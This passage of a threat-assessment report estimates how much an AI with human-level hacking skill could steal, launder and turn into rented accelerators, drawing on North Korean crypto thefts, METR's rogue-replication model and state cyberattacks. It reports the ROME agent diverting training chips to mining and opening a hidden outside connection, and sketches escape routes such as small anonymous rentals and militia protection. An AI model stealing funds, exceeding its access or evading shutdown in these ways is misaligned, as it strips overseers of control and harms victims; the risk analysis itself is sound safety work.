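Several organisations publish totals, but these are hard to combine because each organisation decides which thefts to attribute to North Korea and how to value the coins. The earliest figure below comes from South Korea's spy agency and appears in the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Fortune reports the 2025 figure, which comes from the security company CrowdStrike. White and Greig report the figures from Chainalysis, another tracing company.

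| Period | Estimated theft | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to December 2022 | $1.1 billion | South Korea's spy agency |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | CrowdStrike |
| All years to the end of 2025 | At least $6.75 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |
| 2017 to October 2026 | $12.8 billion | TRM Labs |
| 2021 to 2026 | More than $13 billion | Chainalysis |

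Chainalysis's $6.75 billion and TRM's $7.4 billion are both estimates of the total North Korea has stolen, so adding them would count thefts twice. TRM's figures imply that North Korea had stolen $5.4 billion before 2026, which is $1.35 billion less than Chainalysis counted. Either company's figures can show how theft has changed over time, as long as we use the same company's figures throughout.

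The income is also uneven. Without the Binance theft, TRM's figure for the first ten months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, and without the Bybit theft, CrowdStrike's figure for 2025 would be less than $600 million. According to TRM, five of the 100 incidents account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each, close to the $40 million in the invented theft case at the start of this report.

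### What the money buys

Heavy sanctions make it hard for North Korea to earn foreign currency, so stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of income for the government. UN investigators say it has used much of the money for its ballistic missile programme. White cites American officials who claimed in 2023 that cybercrime paid for about half of that programme. Outsiders can't inspect North Korea's accounts, so the share is probably a rough guess, but there is wide agreement that the thefts help pay for weapons.

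North Korea can sometimes spend stolen cryptocurrency without first converting it into ordinary money. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of countries that monitors breaches of the sanctions, reported in 2025 that North Korea had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and raw materials, including copper for munitions. An AI might find it easier to pay a willing seller in cryptocurrency than to open a bank account.

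### How much AI the hackers used

The attackers in these cases used some AI, but humans seem to have done most of the important work. The Binance attackers misused one of the company's own AI tools after breaking in. In some FaceStealer attacks, the hackers used AI to make fake videos of well-known people in the cryptocurrency business. The FBI has not established whether FaceStealer played any part in the Binance theft.

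The laundering looked automated, with money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, thought this was probably ordinary automation supervised by people, not an AI agent. An investigator at Chainalysis said the hackers had prepared the procedures in advance, so each stage began as soon as the money for it arrived.

The thefts are therefore better evidence of what skilled people can do than of what AI can do. That makes them useful for testing the human-team limit, because they show what an attacker could steal without superhuman ability. If AI agents had done most of the hacking, the thefts might have depended on superhuman ability.

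### From North Korea to an AI

The argument that an AI could do the same has four premises:

1. Human teams have stolen billions of dollars by hacking.
2. An AI at the human-team limit could carry out similar thefts.
3. The AI could keep and spend a useful share of the money.
4. Nobody would shut the AI down before it had used the money.

If all four are true, an AI that hacks no better than a skilled human team could pay for whatever comes next in its plan.

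The thefts themselves are well established, despite North Korea's denial.

An AI's test scores may overstate its ability to carry out similar thefts. The best models can already cross a well-built simulated network in less than a day once they have a foothold, but the Binance attackers needed about five months from their first break-in and had to avoid detection for weeks at a time. They also had to hold a convincing job interview over live video. An AI could probably produce the face and the voice but might not be convincing, since the agent that tried to fool a software maintainer in AISI's test failed.

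However, an AI could afford to fail often. Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If each of those attempts and the successful one had cost $1 million, the upper limit on RAND's ladder for one operation by a criminal syndicate, the total would have been $58 million, and the theft brought in far more than $1 billion. AI agents would probably make each attempt cheaper, so an AI could still profit with a lower success rate than North Korea's.

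An AI may also be able to get into companies' systems in ways that North Korea can't. Companies give AI tools access to these systems, and Binance's attackers found one of those tools useful. A hostile AI already working inside a company would start with some of the access that the attackers spent months acquiring.

Keeping the money would be harder for an AI than for North Korea. The country has dealt with launderers for years, and they know it will bring them more business. A new thief has no such reputation, and couldn't go to the police if a launderer stole its coins. I don't think this rules the thefts out, since criminals often deal with strangers and an AI could pose as a human gang. It could also start with smaller thefts that attract less attention. But it would probably pay launderers more and lose more to fraud.

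The analogy is weakest on the premise about being shut down. North Korea has territory, an army and a government that protects its hackers. The FBI named the group within two days but couldn't arrest its members. The country was also already under heavy sanctions, so it had little to lose from being caught again.

An AI runs on computers that belong to somebody. If investigators worked out that an AI had robbed an exchange, they would look for those computers as well as the money, and the owners could switch them off. The AI might have copies elsewhere, but it would have to pay for them and keep them hidden during the search. It might therefore manage only one or two large thefts, whereas North Korea has carried out about 100 over almost ten years.

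However, investigators would have to realise that the thief was an AI. They recognised North Korea partly by habits from its earlier thefts. An AI stealing for the first time would have no such history, and investigators might well mistake it for a criminal gang. North Korea also needs enough money to support a government and a weapons programme, while an AI might need only enough for its next few months of computing.

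The analogy with North Korea is strong evidence that an AI with human-level skill could steal a useful amount of money. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could live on theft for years, because North Korea has been able to do that partly because it is a state.

### The skill needed and the limit on takings

On RAND's ladder, the Binance theft looks like level 4, the work of a leading state's hackers. It took months of preparation, malware that security software didn't recognise, and a detailed understanding of how the exchange approved payments. White writes that few attackers could manage a theft of this size. We don't know how many people took part. TraderTraitor is one of several groups that grew out of a single North Korean hacking unit, according to Barnhart, so it may have had help.

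The skill an AI would need to gather resources by hacking depends on how much it tries to steal. Matching a good criminal team would probably be enough to steal tens of millions of dollars. To steal billions, the AI would need to match the best state hackers or make enough attempts to get lucky.

More copies of the AI could attack more companies, but they would help only up to a point, because few exchanges have billions of dollars to steal and the copies couldn't each rob the same exchange. Binance is the largest, so it would be difficult to find a target for a single theft much bigger than this one.

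Exchanges and issuers also react to thefts. They froze nearly half of the Binance money, and they may be quicker next time, since Binance now has the emergency procedures it had to invent during the attack. Binance has also tightened its controls on employees' computers and on payments. A series of thefts on this scale would presumably lead other exchanges to keep less money accessible from the internet and to delay large withdrawals.

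Relying too heavily on this reaction would be a mistake. The whole industry knew about the Bybit theft, yet 20 months later the same group stole four times as much from a larger exchange. Defenders had become better at freezing money, but an issuer that responds in 37 minutes is still too slow to stop a thief who takes most of the money in 20. Freezing also can't undo a transfer that has already happened, and it doesn't work on bitcoin or ether.

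In practice, an AI with human-level skill could therefore probably steal at most a few billion dollars in one exceptional theft, and perhaps several hundred million to a billion dollars a year in smaller ones for as long as it could avoid being shut down. These figures are rough because they assume that an AI would do about as well as North Korea and that exchanges would not become much harder to rob. An AI would need far less money to rent its first servers, so the limit would matter mainly to an AI whose plans required computing power on the scale of a large AI company.

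## Turning stolen money and access into computing power

An AI acting for itself needs computing power before anything else. A human thief who loses all his money can still plan another robbery, but an AI that isn't running on a computer can't plan, spend money or notice that somebody is looking for it. North Korea can spend stolen money directly on missiles, while an AI would first have to pay for the computing power it runs on.

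Advanced AI models run on accelerators, which are chips built to do huge numbers of calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. The H100 is no longer the newest of these, but it is a convenient unit for measuring computing power because so many companies rent it out.

### Money, computing power and footholds

A hacker can gather three kinds of asset. Money lasts until somebody freezes it. Computing power can't be stored, so any chip time the hacker doesn't use is lost. A foothold in someone else's system lasts until the owner notices it or happens to replace the machine.

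An attacker can turn each asset into the others, but loses something each time.

| From | To | How | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Computing power | Renting or buying chips | Identity checks, supply |
| Money | Footholds | Buying stolen access from criminals | Access that is fake or out of date |
| Computing power | Money | Paid work, fraud, mining cryptocurrency | Competition, the need for a legal owner |
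| Computing power | Footholds | Running more copies that hack | The skill of each copy |
| Footholds | Money | Theft and extortion | Freezing, laundering costs |
| Footholds | Computing power | Using the victim's chips | Few victims have suitable chips, and heavy use is visible |

Hacked computers are hard to turn into computing power for an AI. The files of a large, openly available AI model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes. That is tens of thousands of times larger than WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, which was under 4 megabytes. Even if an attacker managed to copy the model to an ordinary office computer, the computer couldn't run it. An AI with access to computers in ten thousand offices could steal from those offices or use their machines to hide, but it would still need to do most of its computing elsewhere.

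Access to the right systems is worth far more. A stolen password for a company's cloud account might let an AI use hundreds of accelerators at once. However, the company would see the bill, and cloud providers look for sudden jumps in use.

Building a large base of hacked machines also takes work. The Chinese state hacking group APT1 used more than a thousand servers around the world to disguise where its attacks came from. A researcher who looked at such groups in 2023 guessed from intuition that a base of this size would take skilled people at least 10,000 hours to build. This rough figure helps show how the number of AI copies doing the work changes the problem.

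The researcher divided the hours of work by the number of AI copies, how many times faster than a person each one works, and the fraction of its time it can spend on the task. For example, 100 copies that work five times as fast as people would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, if humans are supervising them and they can secretly spend only 1% of their time on the task. If nobody is supervising them and they can spend all their time on it, they would need 20 hours.

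The real job would take longer than 20 hours, because some of it is waiting for victims to make mistakes. The calculation also assumes that every copy is as good as a skilled person. Still, it suggests that an AI with a few hundred accelerators would have enough labour, and would be more likely to run short of things that people control, such as chips and bank accounts.

### What $2.4 billion would rent

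After the Binance theft, the attackers held about $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. Suppose an AI had that money and could spend all of it on renting accelerators for a year. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

number of accelerators = money ÷ (hourly price × 8,760)

At a round price of $2.50 an hour, one accelerator costs $21,900 a year, and $2.4 billion rents about 110,000 of them.

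Prices in late 2026 were a little higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November and newer chips at two to four times as much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a mid-October price of $2.74 on an index of completed rentals and a median advertised price of $3.53. A buyer without a track record would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

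| Chip and price | Dollars per hour | Number that $2.4 billion rents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals, October | 2.74 | 100,000 |
| H100, 28 November | 2.95 | 93,000 |
| H100, advertised, October | 3.53 | 78,000 |
| H200, 28 November | 6.88 | 40,000 |
| B200, 28 November | 9.52 | 29,000 |
| B300, 28 November | 10.85 | 25,000 |

Each newer chip does more work, so the smaller numbers near the bottom don't mean the AI would get proportionally less computing power for its money. These figures also don't include the launderers' cut. If launderers kept half, the AI could rent about 46,000 H100s at the late November price.

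Even 93,000 H100s would be well short of what a leading AI company uses. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would get access to up to a million of Google's AI chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. Including servers and cooling, 93,000 H100s would draw roughly 130 megawatts, about an eighth of a gigawatt. The $2.4 billion also looks small next to Anthropic's revenue, which was running at more than $25 billion a year by early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that rate, the company takes in $2.4 billion about every five weeks.

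So the largest hacking theft on record would pay for a mid-sized AI company's computing power for a year, after which the AI would need the same amount again. Based on the previous section, an AI with human-level skill might steal several hundred million to a billion dollars a year in smaller thefts. If it spent all of this on computing power, it could rent about 12,000 to 39,000 H100s year-round.

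### Whether anybody would sell to an unknown buyer

The calculation assumes that an AI with $2.4 billion could get 93,000 chips on the market. Small purchases do seem to be easy. A participant in one online discussion of this problem said they had just rented three machines, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. Some marketplaces also accept cryptocurrency and let software agents pay for their own computing. One of these advertised hundreds of H100s, which would be plenty to keep an AI running but is less than 1% of those 93,000 chips.

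Larger purchases bring the AI into contact with people who ask questions. A big cloud provider that reserves thousands of chips for one customer usually wants a real company with a credit history, and it also has to check that the sale doesn't break export controls. An AI could instead own its chips, but it would need people to buy, collect, install and maintain them, and any of those people might steal the equipment or go to the police.

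An AI with plenty of labour could try making thousands of small purchases instead of large ones. Renting 93,000 H100s in lots of 24 would take nearly 3,900 rentals. If each had a one in a thousand chance of prompting an investigation, we should expect about four investigations, and the chance of having none would be 2%. A discovery wouldn't necessarily expose the other rentals, but investigators would learn what to look for, so later rentals would be riskier.

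Supply also varies a lot. SemiAnalysis reported a run on GPUs in early 2026, with H100 rental prices up 40%. At such a time, even a respectable company with money might not find chips to rent. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of capacity they had rented. Such startups may be less choosy about their customers. An AI would therefore find it easier to get chips in a slump than in a boom, regardless of how well it hacks.

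These figures suggest that money stops being the main constraint well below $2.4 billion. An AI could probably rent hundreds of accelerators without much trouble, and thousands if it were careful. To get tens of thousands, it would have to deceive large companies for months or find a partner willing to buy for it.

### METR's replication model

METR, which produced the time-horizon estimates, published a paper on this problem in November 2024, when AI systems were worse at hacking than they are now. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* described how AI agents outside human control might build up a large population.

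In the model, an AI first escapes its developer's control, perhaps because somebody steals it, the developer publishes it, or the AI copies itself. Some copies then operate without any human in charge. They earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies, which earn more money. Meanwhile, they spread out and hide so that the authorities can't shut them all down. Eventually there are enough of them to do serious harm.

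METR used business email compromise as its example of how AI agents could make money. In this fraud, criminals pose as a manager or supplier and persuade a company to pay them. METR estimated that AI agents with 5% of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought the agents could multiply to thousands or even millions of "human-equivalents", each doing about as much work as one person, and found no decisive barrier to replication on this scale.

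A rough calculation suggests the two estimates are compatible. At the late November price, $300 million a year rents about 11,600 H100s. One estimate from the online discussion is that a very large model would need about 160 H100s, which together might produce 15,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. If each copy of the AI needs 50 tokens a second, 160 chips can run 300 copies, and 11,600 can run about 22,000. This is within METR's range, though much nearer the bottom. Running millions of copies would require a smaller model, better chips or a lot more money.

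METR nevertheless gave this threat a lower priority than others and was concentrating on AI that can automate AI research. There are good reasons for this. An AI working inside a leading company already runs on the chips that an escaped copy would have to find and pay for. A company that automates its research might also make its AI much more capable quickly, while escaped copies would spend much of their effort keeping themselves running. And if anyone can steal or download an AI, human criminals and governments will have it too, and some of them will have more chips than the escaped copies do.

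The hacking skill the model requires seemed speculative in 2024 but seems ordinary now. The model also assumes that the AI can stay hidden for years while spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and that assumption has not become comparably more plausible.

### How an autonomous hacker might get its resources

The researchers who defined highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) listed acquiring money and computing power as one of five things such an AI must be able to do. They thought a first deployment would need tens to hundreds of H100s. Renting 100 H100s at $2.95 an hour each costs about $2.6 million a year.

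This is a small amount compared with what thieves take. In the hypothetical theft, an AI stole $40 million and police recovered a third. With the remaining $27 million or so, the AI could rent about 1,000 H100s for a year if it paid launderers nothing.

The researchers expected that renting cloud computing and stealing other people's cloud accounts would be the easiest routes. Stealing an account doesn't require money first, so the hacker has nothing to launder, but the owner can cancel the account at any moment. The AI's own data centre would be much harder to switch off, but would need the most money and human help.

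Besides stealing money, an AI might earn it through online jobs or trading, or ask for donations. One experimental chatbot gathered a following online, received $50,000 from an investor, and became a millionaire on paper by promoting a cryptocurrency someone else had created. But the chatbot was part of an art project and people knew they were dealing with an AI, so an AI in hiding couldn't count on the same generosity.

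They saw laundering as the main constraint on living off crime, as it was for North Korea. Ordinary bank accounts must belong to a person or a company, so an AI needs a human or a convincing false identity to use one. Cryptocurrency wallets don't have this requirement, but not every seller accepts cryptocurrency.

In the RepliBench tests of 2025, Black and colleagues found that AI agents could set up machines through cloud providers' systems but failed every identity check. Those models are now far out of date, and newer ones are better at most of the skills involved, so the failures may have been due more to the limits of 2025 models than to the difficulty of the checks.

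### The ROME incident

In one documented case, an AI agent tried to turn computing power into money, and may have succeeded. The agent, ROME, is designed for programming and similar tasks. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which lets a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior leads to success. During this training, ROME could run its own code on Alibaba Cloud servers.

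The developers report in *Let It Flow* (2025) that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Something was trying to get into the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer does calculations for a chance to earn coins. The team at first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside hacker.

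But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The developers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted accelerators from training to mining, and in the most striking case it had opened a hidden connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network. The agent had not been instructed to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

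This is good evidence that an agent can start diverting computing power without anyone telling it to, but weaker evidence that this agent was trying to become independent. *Let It Flow* doesn't report how much was mined, who would have received the coins, or any plan by the agent to spend them. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests a step towards some further goal, but they don't establish what that goal was. The agent may have been repeating something common in its training data, since people who break into cloud servers very often use them for mining.

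Mining cryptocurrency on an accelerator also generally earns much less than the chip costs to rent, so it only makes sense for somebody who isn't paying for the chip. An AI that wanted computing power and already had some would usually do better to use it for its own work than to mine with it.

The developers saw nothing wrong in the training results. They learned of the mining when an ordinary security product detected unusual network traffic. An agent that used the chips only for reasoning, without contacting anything outside, would have left fewer signs in the network traffic.

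### How far self-sustaining AI could grow

Researchers disagree about how large a population of self-supporting AIs could become. Some of the disagreement disappears when we separate whether the population could survive from whether it could grow.

Those who worry about self-sustaining AI have the better argument about survival. Ordinary criminals have the skills involved, and one sceptic in the online discussion agreed that a decent, not necessarily amazing, software engineer could probably manage the technical side. Large numbers of H100s and gaming chips are scattered around the world untracked, and countries differ in how strictly they control sales. An AI that needs only a few hundred accelerators would be seeking a tiny share of this very large market. Authorities also have a poor record of eliminating criminal networks, even after years of trying.

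The sceptics' main reply is that an AI becomes easier to find as it grows, because more copies use more chips, and somebody has to sell those chips, house them and supply the electricity. They think it would be hard to stop an AI from stealing but comparatively easy to stop it from paying for computing. Governments have started to restrict the chip trade for other reasons. EconoTimes reported that in late November Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to hold back server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries while Washington tightened controls on Chinese access. But such controls target large shipments and would do little about somebody renting 24 chips.

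The two sides disagree less about growth than they first appear to. The participant who argued most firmly that such AIs would be hard to eliminate did not expect them to get even 5% of the world's GPUs. He thought the world could deny them most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments became more careful about who received new chips.

An AI that rents computing power with stolen money would probably hold a shrinking share of the total as legitimate companies expand. Suppose those companies double their computing power in a year. An AI that holds 1% of the total must then double its own to stay at 1%, while still paying rent on what it already had. Companies can raise this money from investors and customers, but the AI would have to steal twice as much from victims who had been warned.

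An AI could become more capable even as its share of computing power shrinks. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of two to three each year. An AI with a fixed number of chips could therefore run more copies or a better model each year, if it could get the improvements. It might download some of them, since developers publish many models and methods. But leading companies would have the same improvements and more chips, so the AI would not catch up.

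How much this matters depends on what the AI is trying to do. Robbing companies or causing a disaster depends mainly on the AI's absolute ability, so the danger grows with that ability even if everyone else's grows faster. Taking control from governments and companies that have their own AI systems depends much more on relative strength, so a 1% share would be a serious handicap.

The HACCA researchers discuss two developments that could prove the sceptics' forecast wrong. The first is a method that lets an AI keep learning from experience using little computing power. An AI in hiding would be unlikely to have the resources of a large AI company, which it would need to train a new leading model from scratch, but it might have enough to improve gradually. Defenders could use the same method, so the AI wouldn't necessarily pull ahead of them.

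An AI might also seek protection from a government or militia. A weak state or a local militia might give it space and electricity in return for money, much as militias in Myanmar have protected scam centres. North Korea might be interested in a partner that steals cryptocurrency, and could protect the AI as it protects its own hackers. Making such a deal would take abilities quite different from hacking, because the AI would have to negotiate with people who had good reason to distrust it and might prefer to seize the machines and keep the money. The researchers considered this highly speculative.

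### What a large stock of resources doesn't give

If the AI did far better than any of this suggests and got all 93,000 H100s, it could run about 170,000 copies of a very large model, by the estimates used above. Those copies could do a great deal of skilled work, such as writing software, looking for flaws, running businesses, persuading people and doing research.

Those chips would all still be in buildings with a power supply, and most of the buildings would belong to somebody else. The chips themselves would not stop people from finding and disconnecting them, though how quickly people could do so is a separate problem. The leading AI companies own or rent far more computing power than this, and a government can still send police to their offices. To disempower anyone, the AI would have to turn its labour into something that can stop police officers, engineers and soldiers from acting.

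## The most that state cyberattacks have disrupted

For nearly twenty years, governments have used hackers to stop machines, and their attacks are the best evidence of how much hacking alone can disable. *Disruption* here means stopping or degrading a service that people rely on, such as electricity or phone calls. Theft and spying don't count, because the victim's systems keep working.

We can measure disruption by how many people an attack affects, how severely and for how long, and whether it physically destroys anything. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* calls the number of targets affected the *scale* of an attack and the severity at each target its *scope*. If a hundred wind farms lose their remote monitoring but their turbines keep turning, the scale is large but the scope is small. Preparation time also matters, because an attack that takes two years to set up is hard to repeat.

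### The largest attacks up to 2023

Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the clearest case of physical destruction. It attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium, and made them run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The plant's control network was isolated from outside networks, so somebody probably had to carry the program in. The attackers spent years on it and reportedly practised on centrifuges of the same model.

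Russian hackers caused the first known blackout by cyberattack in December 2015. They had broken into three Ukrainian electricity companies at least six months earlier, and they cut power to about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. A year later they cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour.

NotPetya, in June 2017, spread much further. It was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Russian military hackers put it into an update for a Ukrainian accounting program, and it wiped computers in more than 60 countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

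An hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network. Some of the modems connected about 5,800 German wind turbines to their operators. The operators lost remote access, but the turbines kept generating power.

The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest phone company, affected the most people. Its 24 million mobile customers lost service on 12 December 2023, and some air-raid sirens stopped working. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company since at least May and had wiped thousands of servers. Even so, the customers who lost service were about 0.3% of the world's population, and many could switch to another phone company.

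### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from Poland's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. The hackers wrecked the software on controllers at the farms, so the grid companies lost contact with the farms, which kept producing electricity. According to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped. At the heating plant, security software blocked the destructive program.

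CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that hackers had also reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, and had stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system there. The operators responded quickly, and nobody lost heating. CERT Polska linked the December campaign to a group associated with Russia's security service, while two security companies attributed it to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

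Five days later, parts of Caracas lost power while American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hackers may well have helped, but nobody has shown that they caused the blackout. President Trump credited "a certain expertise", and many news reports described a cyberattack. The American military said only that its cyber forces had contributed "layering effects". CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports heavy physical damage to at least three substations, which experts thought could explain the blackout without any hacking. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors harm to civilians, confirmed the location of two of the substations. A Venezuelan engineer told CyberScoop that power returned within minutes in a few areas, as one might expect after a cyberattack, and after a couple of hours in the rest.

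Cyberattacks played a supporting role again when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February. The top American general said cyber forces were among the "first movers" and had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, according to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. He didn't say how many systems they disrupted or for how long.

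Hackers linked to Iran attacked Stryker, an American medical equipment company, on 11 March. The widely repeated figure of 200,000 wiped systems comes from the hackers, according to Cisco Talos, a security research group. The Cipher Brief puts the number of wiped Windows devices at nearly 80,000. The company's ordering and shipping systems were down for almost two weeks, and hospitals had to postpone operations, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. In Maryland, ambulance crews lost the system that sends heart readings to hospitals and had to use their radios instead.

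In July, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. The British government said that the plant was a small generator and that the wider energy system was never at risk (The Irish Times, 2026). Around the same time, hackers attacked more than 30 American water utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. AI may have helped with the water attacks. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that American officials found hackers using an AI-written script against a type of device central to those attacks.

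In October, hackers sabotaged the refrigeration at 700 French supermarkets overnight by changing the defrost settings. ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) reports at least 15 fires. Display cabinets reached 50°C for about six hours, and the shops lost food worth tens of millions of euros, according to YAC News' *Europe's cyber sabotage outpaces its defences* (2026). France blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. In November, a second wave of attacks hit more than 100 establishments across Europe, including French blood banks, but nobody has identified the attackers.

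Newsday also mentions smaller attacks on a Norwegian dam, a Swedish heating plant and a Danish water company. The Danish attack left some houses without water. A report in late November that hackers had blacked out several Israeli cities remains unconfirmed (Industrial Cyber Brief, *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities*, 2026).

| Attack | Reach | What stopped | How long | Physical destruction | Preparation |
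|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | One enrichment plant | Some uranium enrichment | Months | About 1,000 centrifuges | Years |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 225,000 customers | Electricity | 1–6 hours | None | At least 6 months |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | A fifth of the city's electricity | Electricity | About 1 hour | None | Months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Organisations in over 60 countries | Office computers, shipping, factories | Days to weeks | None | At least 10 weeks |
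| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | Satellite internet | Weeks for some users | None, but many modems needed replacing | Not known |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | 24 million customers | Mobile service | 1–8 days | None | At least 7 months |
| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | One dam | Control of water flow | About 4 hours | None | Not known |
| Poland, December 2025 | Over 30 farms and two heating plants | Remote control, one turbine | Briefly at the turbine | None, but many controllers stopped working | Possibly 9 months |
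| Caracas, January 2026 | Parts of the city | Electricity | Minutes to hours | Substations, through physical attack | Probably months |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Military networks | Communications, sensors | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Stryker, March 2026 | One company and its customers | Ordering, shipping | Nearly 2 weeks | None known | Not known |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small power plant | Electricity generation | 4 days | Not known | Not known |
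| US water, July 2026 | Over 30 utilities | Not fully known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| France, October 2026 | 700 supermarkets | Refrigeration | About 6 hours | Food, at least 15 fires | Not known |

None of these state cyberattacks kept a large population without an essential service for two weeks or more. The attacks that affected the most people destroyed data, and the one that destroyed the most industrial equipment did so at a single site.

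### How the attacks ended

Engineers ended the Ukrainian blackouts by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. In 2015, the hackers had also disabled some of the devices that let the control room operate the substations remotely, so the companies had to keep people at some sites for months afterwards. Running the substations by hand was slow and expensive, but it kept the electricity on.

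Other victims replaced machines. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 new modems, and Iran had enough spare centrifuges to keep Natanz running. Companies that lost data restored it from backups or rebuilt their systems. Maersk was lucky to get most of its network back in about ten days. The worm had destroyed nearly every copy of the database that controlled who could log in, but the company found an intact one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the worm arrived.

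Kyivstar began restoring calls within about a day and had all its main services back in eight days. Its engineers did this during a war, against a capable opponent who had spent months inside the company's network.

### Why lasting damage is difficult

Engineers can restore deleted files from backups and turn switches back on, but replacing a wrecked large transformer can take more than a year. An attacker who wants a blackout to last for months therefore has to break equipment that is hard to replace, or keep undoing the repairs.

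Getting into a control system isn't enough to break equipment. Industrial machines usually have safety devices that shut them down before they're damaged, and some of these devices don't depend on the main control computers. The attacker has to understand how a particular site works, which of its protections matter, and how its operators will react when they see something odd. Two power stations may have equipment from different manufacturers, and even identical machines may have different settings.

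Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers around the world but damaged machinery at only one known site. Its makers designed it to attack only when it found the arrangement of equipment at Natanz, partly to avoid harming anyone else. But a less careful version would still have lacked the instructions to wreck a different kind of plant.

The 2016 attack on Kyiv may have been a failed attempt to cause lasting damage. The industrial security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the hackers had also tried to disable protective relays, devices that cut the current before it harms equipment. They apparently expected engineers to restore the power without this protection, which would damage the grid. The hackers made a mistake, and the blackout lasted about an hour.

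Maschmeyer argues that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation tend to lose some of the other two. NotPetya fits this pattern well. It took only weeks to set up and did enormous damage, but it spread beyond its makers' control and hit companies in Russia too. Stuxnet was precise but took years to develop.

The French supermarkets are a partial exception, because the hackers caused physical harm at 700 sites in one night without studying each shop. The shops used similar refrigeration controllers, and every refrigerator has a defrost setting that spoils food if left on too long. But the hackers mostly destroyed food, and fires broke out at only about 2% of the shops. Power stations and telephone exchanges vary more than refrigerators do, and people watch them more closely.

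AI could ease the shortage of people who understand both hacking and turbines. A thousand copies of a capable AI could study a thousand sites at once, using manuals, stolen plans and control-system readings. They would still have trouble testing their attacks without the real equipment, and a mistake like the one in Kyiv could waste months of work.

### What the CrowdStrike outage adds

The largest sudden computer failure on record was an accident rather than an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent computers running its software a faulty update that made Windows crash every time it started. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million machines, or less than 1% of all Windows computers.

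This outage is a useful natural experiment because it shows how much disruption a shared failure can cause, separate from the skill needed to cause one. The machines failed together because they all relied on the same supplier, and many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Recovery was slow at first, because a crashed computer couldn't download a repair and someone often had to fix it in person. But CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the affected software was running again six days later. If the same percentage applied to the 8.5 million machines, about 255,000 were still not working, too few to stop a country from functioning.

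An attacker who controlled such an update could do much more damage. CrowdStrike's update left files intact, and the company helped with repairs, but a hostile update could erase disks and attack backups. The SolarWinds and NotPetya hackers both got into their victims' networks through software updates, so skilled human teams can use the general method. An attack that wiped 8.5 million machines would be far larger than anything in the table.

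We don't know how long recovery would take. Maersk rebuilt tens of thousands of wiped computers in ten days, but it could hire outside experts and buy new machines, which would run short if thousands of companies needed them at once. Weeks or months of severe disruption seem plausible. Most of the world's computers would still work, though, because no single company's security software runs on most of them.

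### Whether states have held back

States may be able to cause more disruption than any known attack has, since they have reasons to hold back. An attack on a rival's power grid could start a war. Hackers also usually lose their access to a network once they use it for an attack, and undetected access is valuable for spying.

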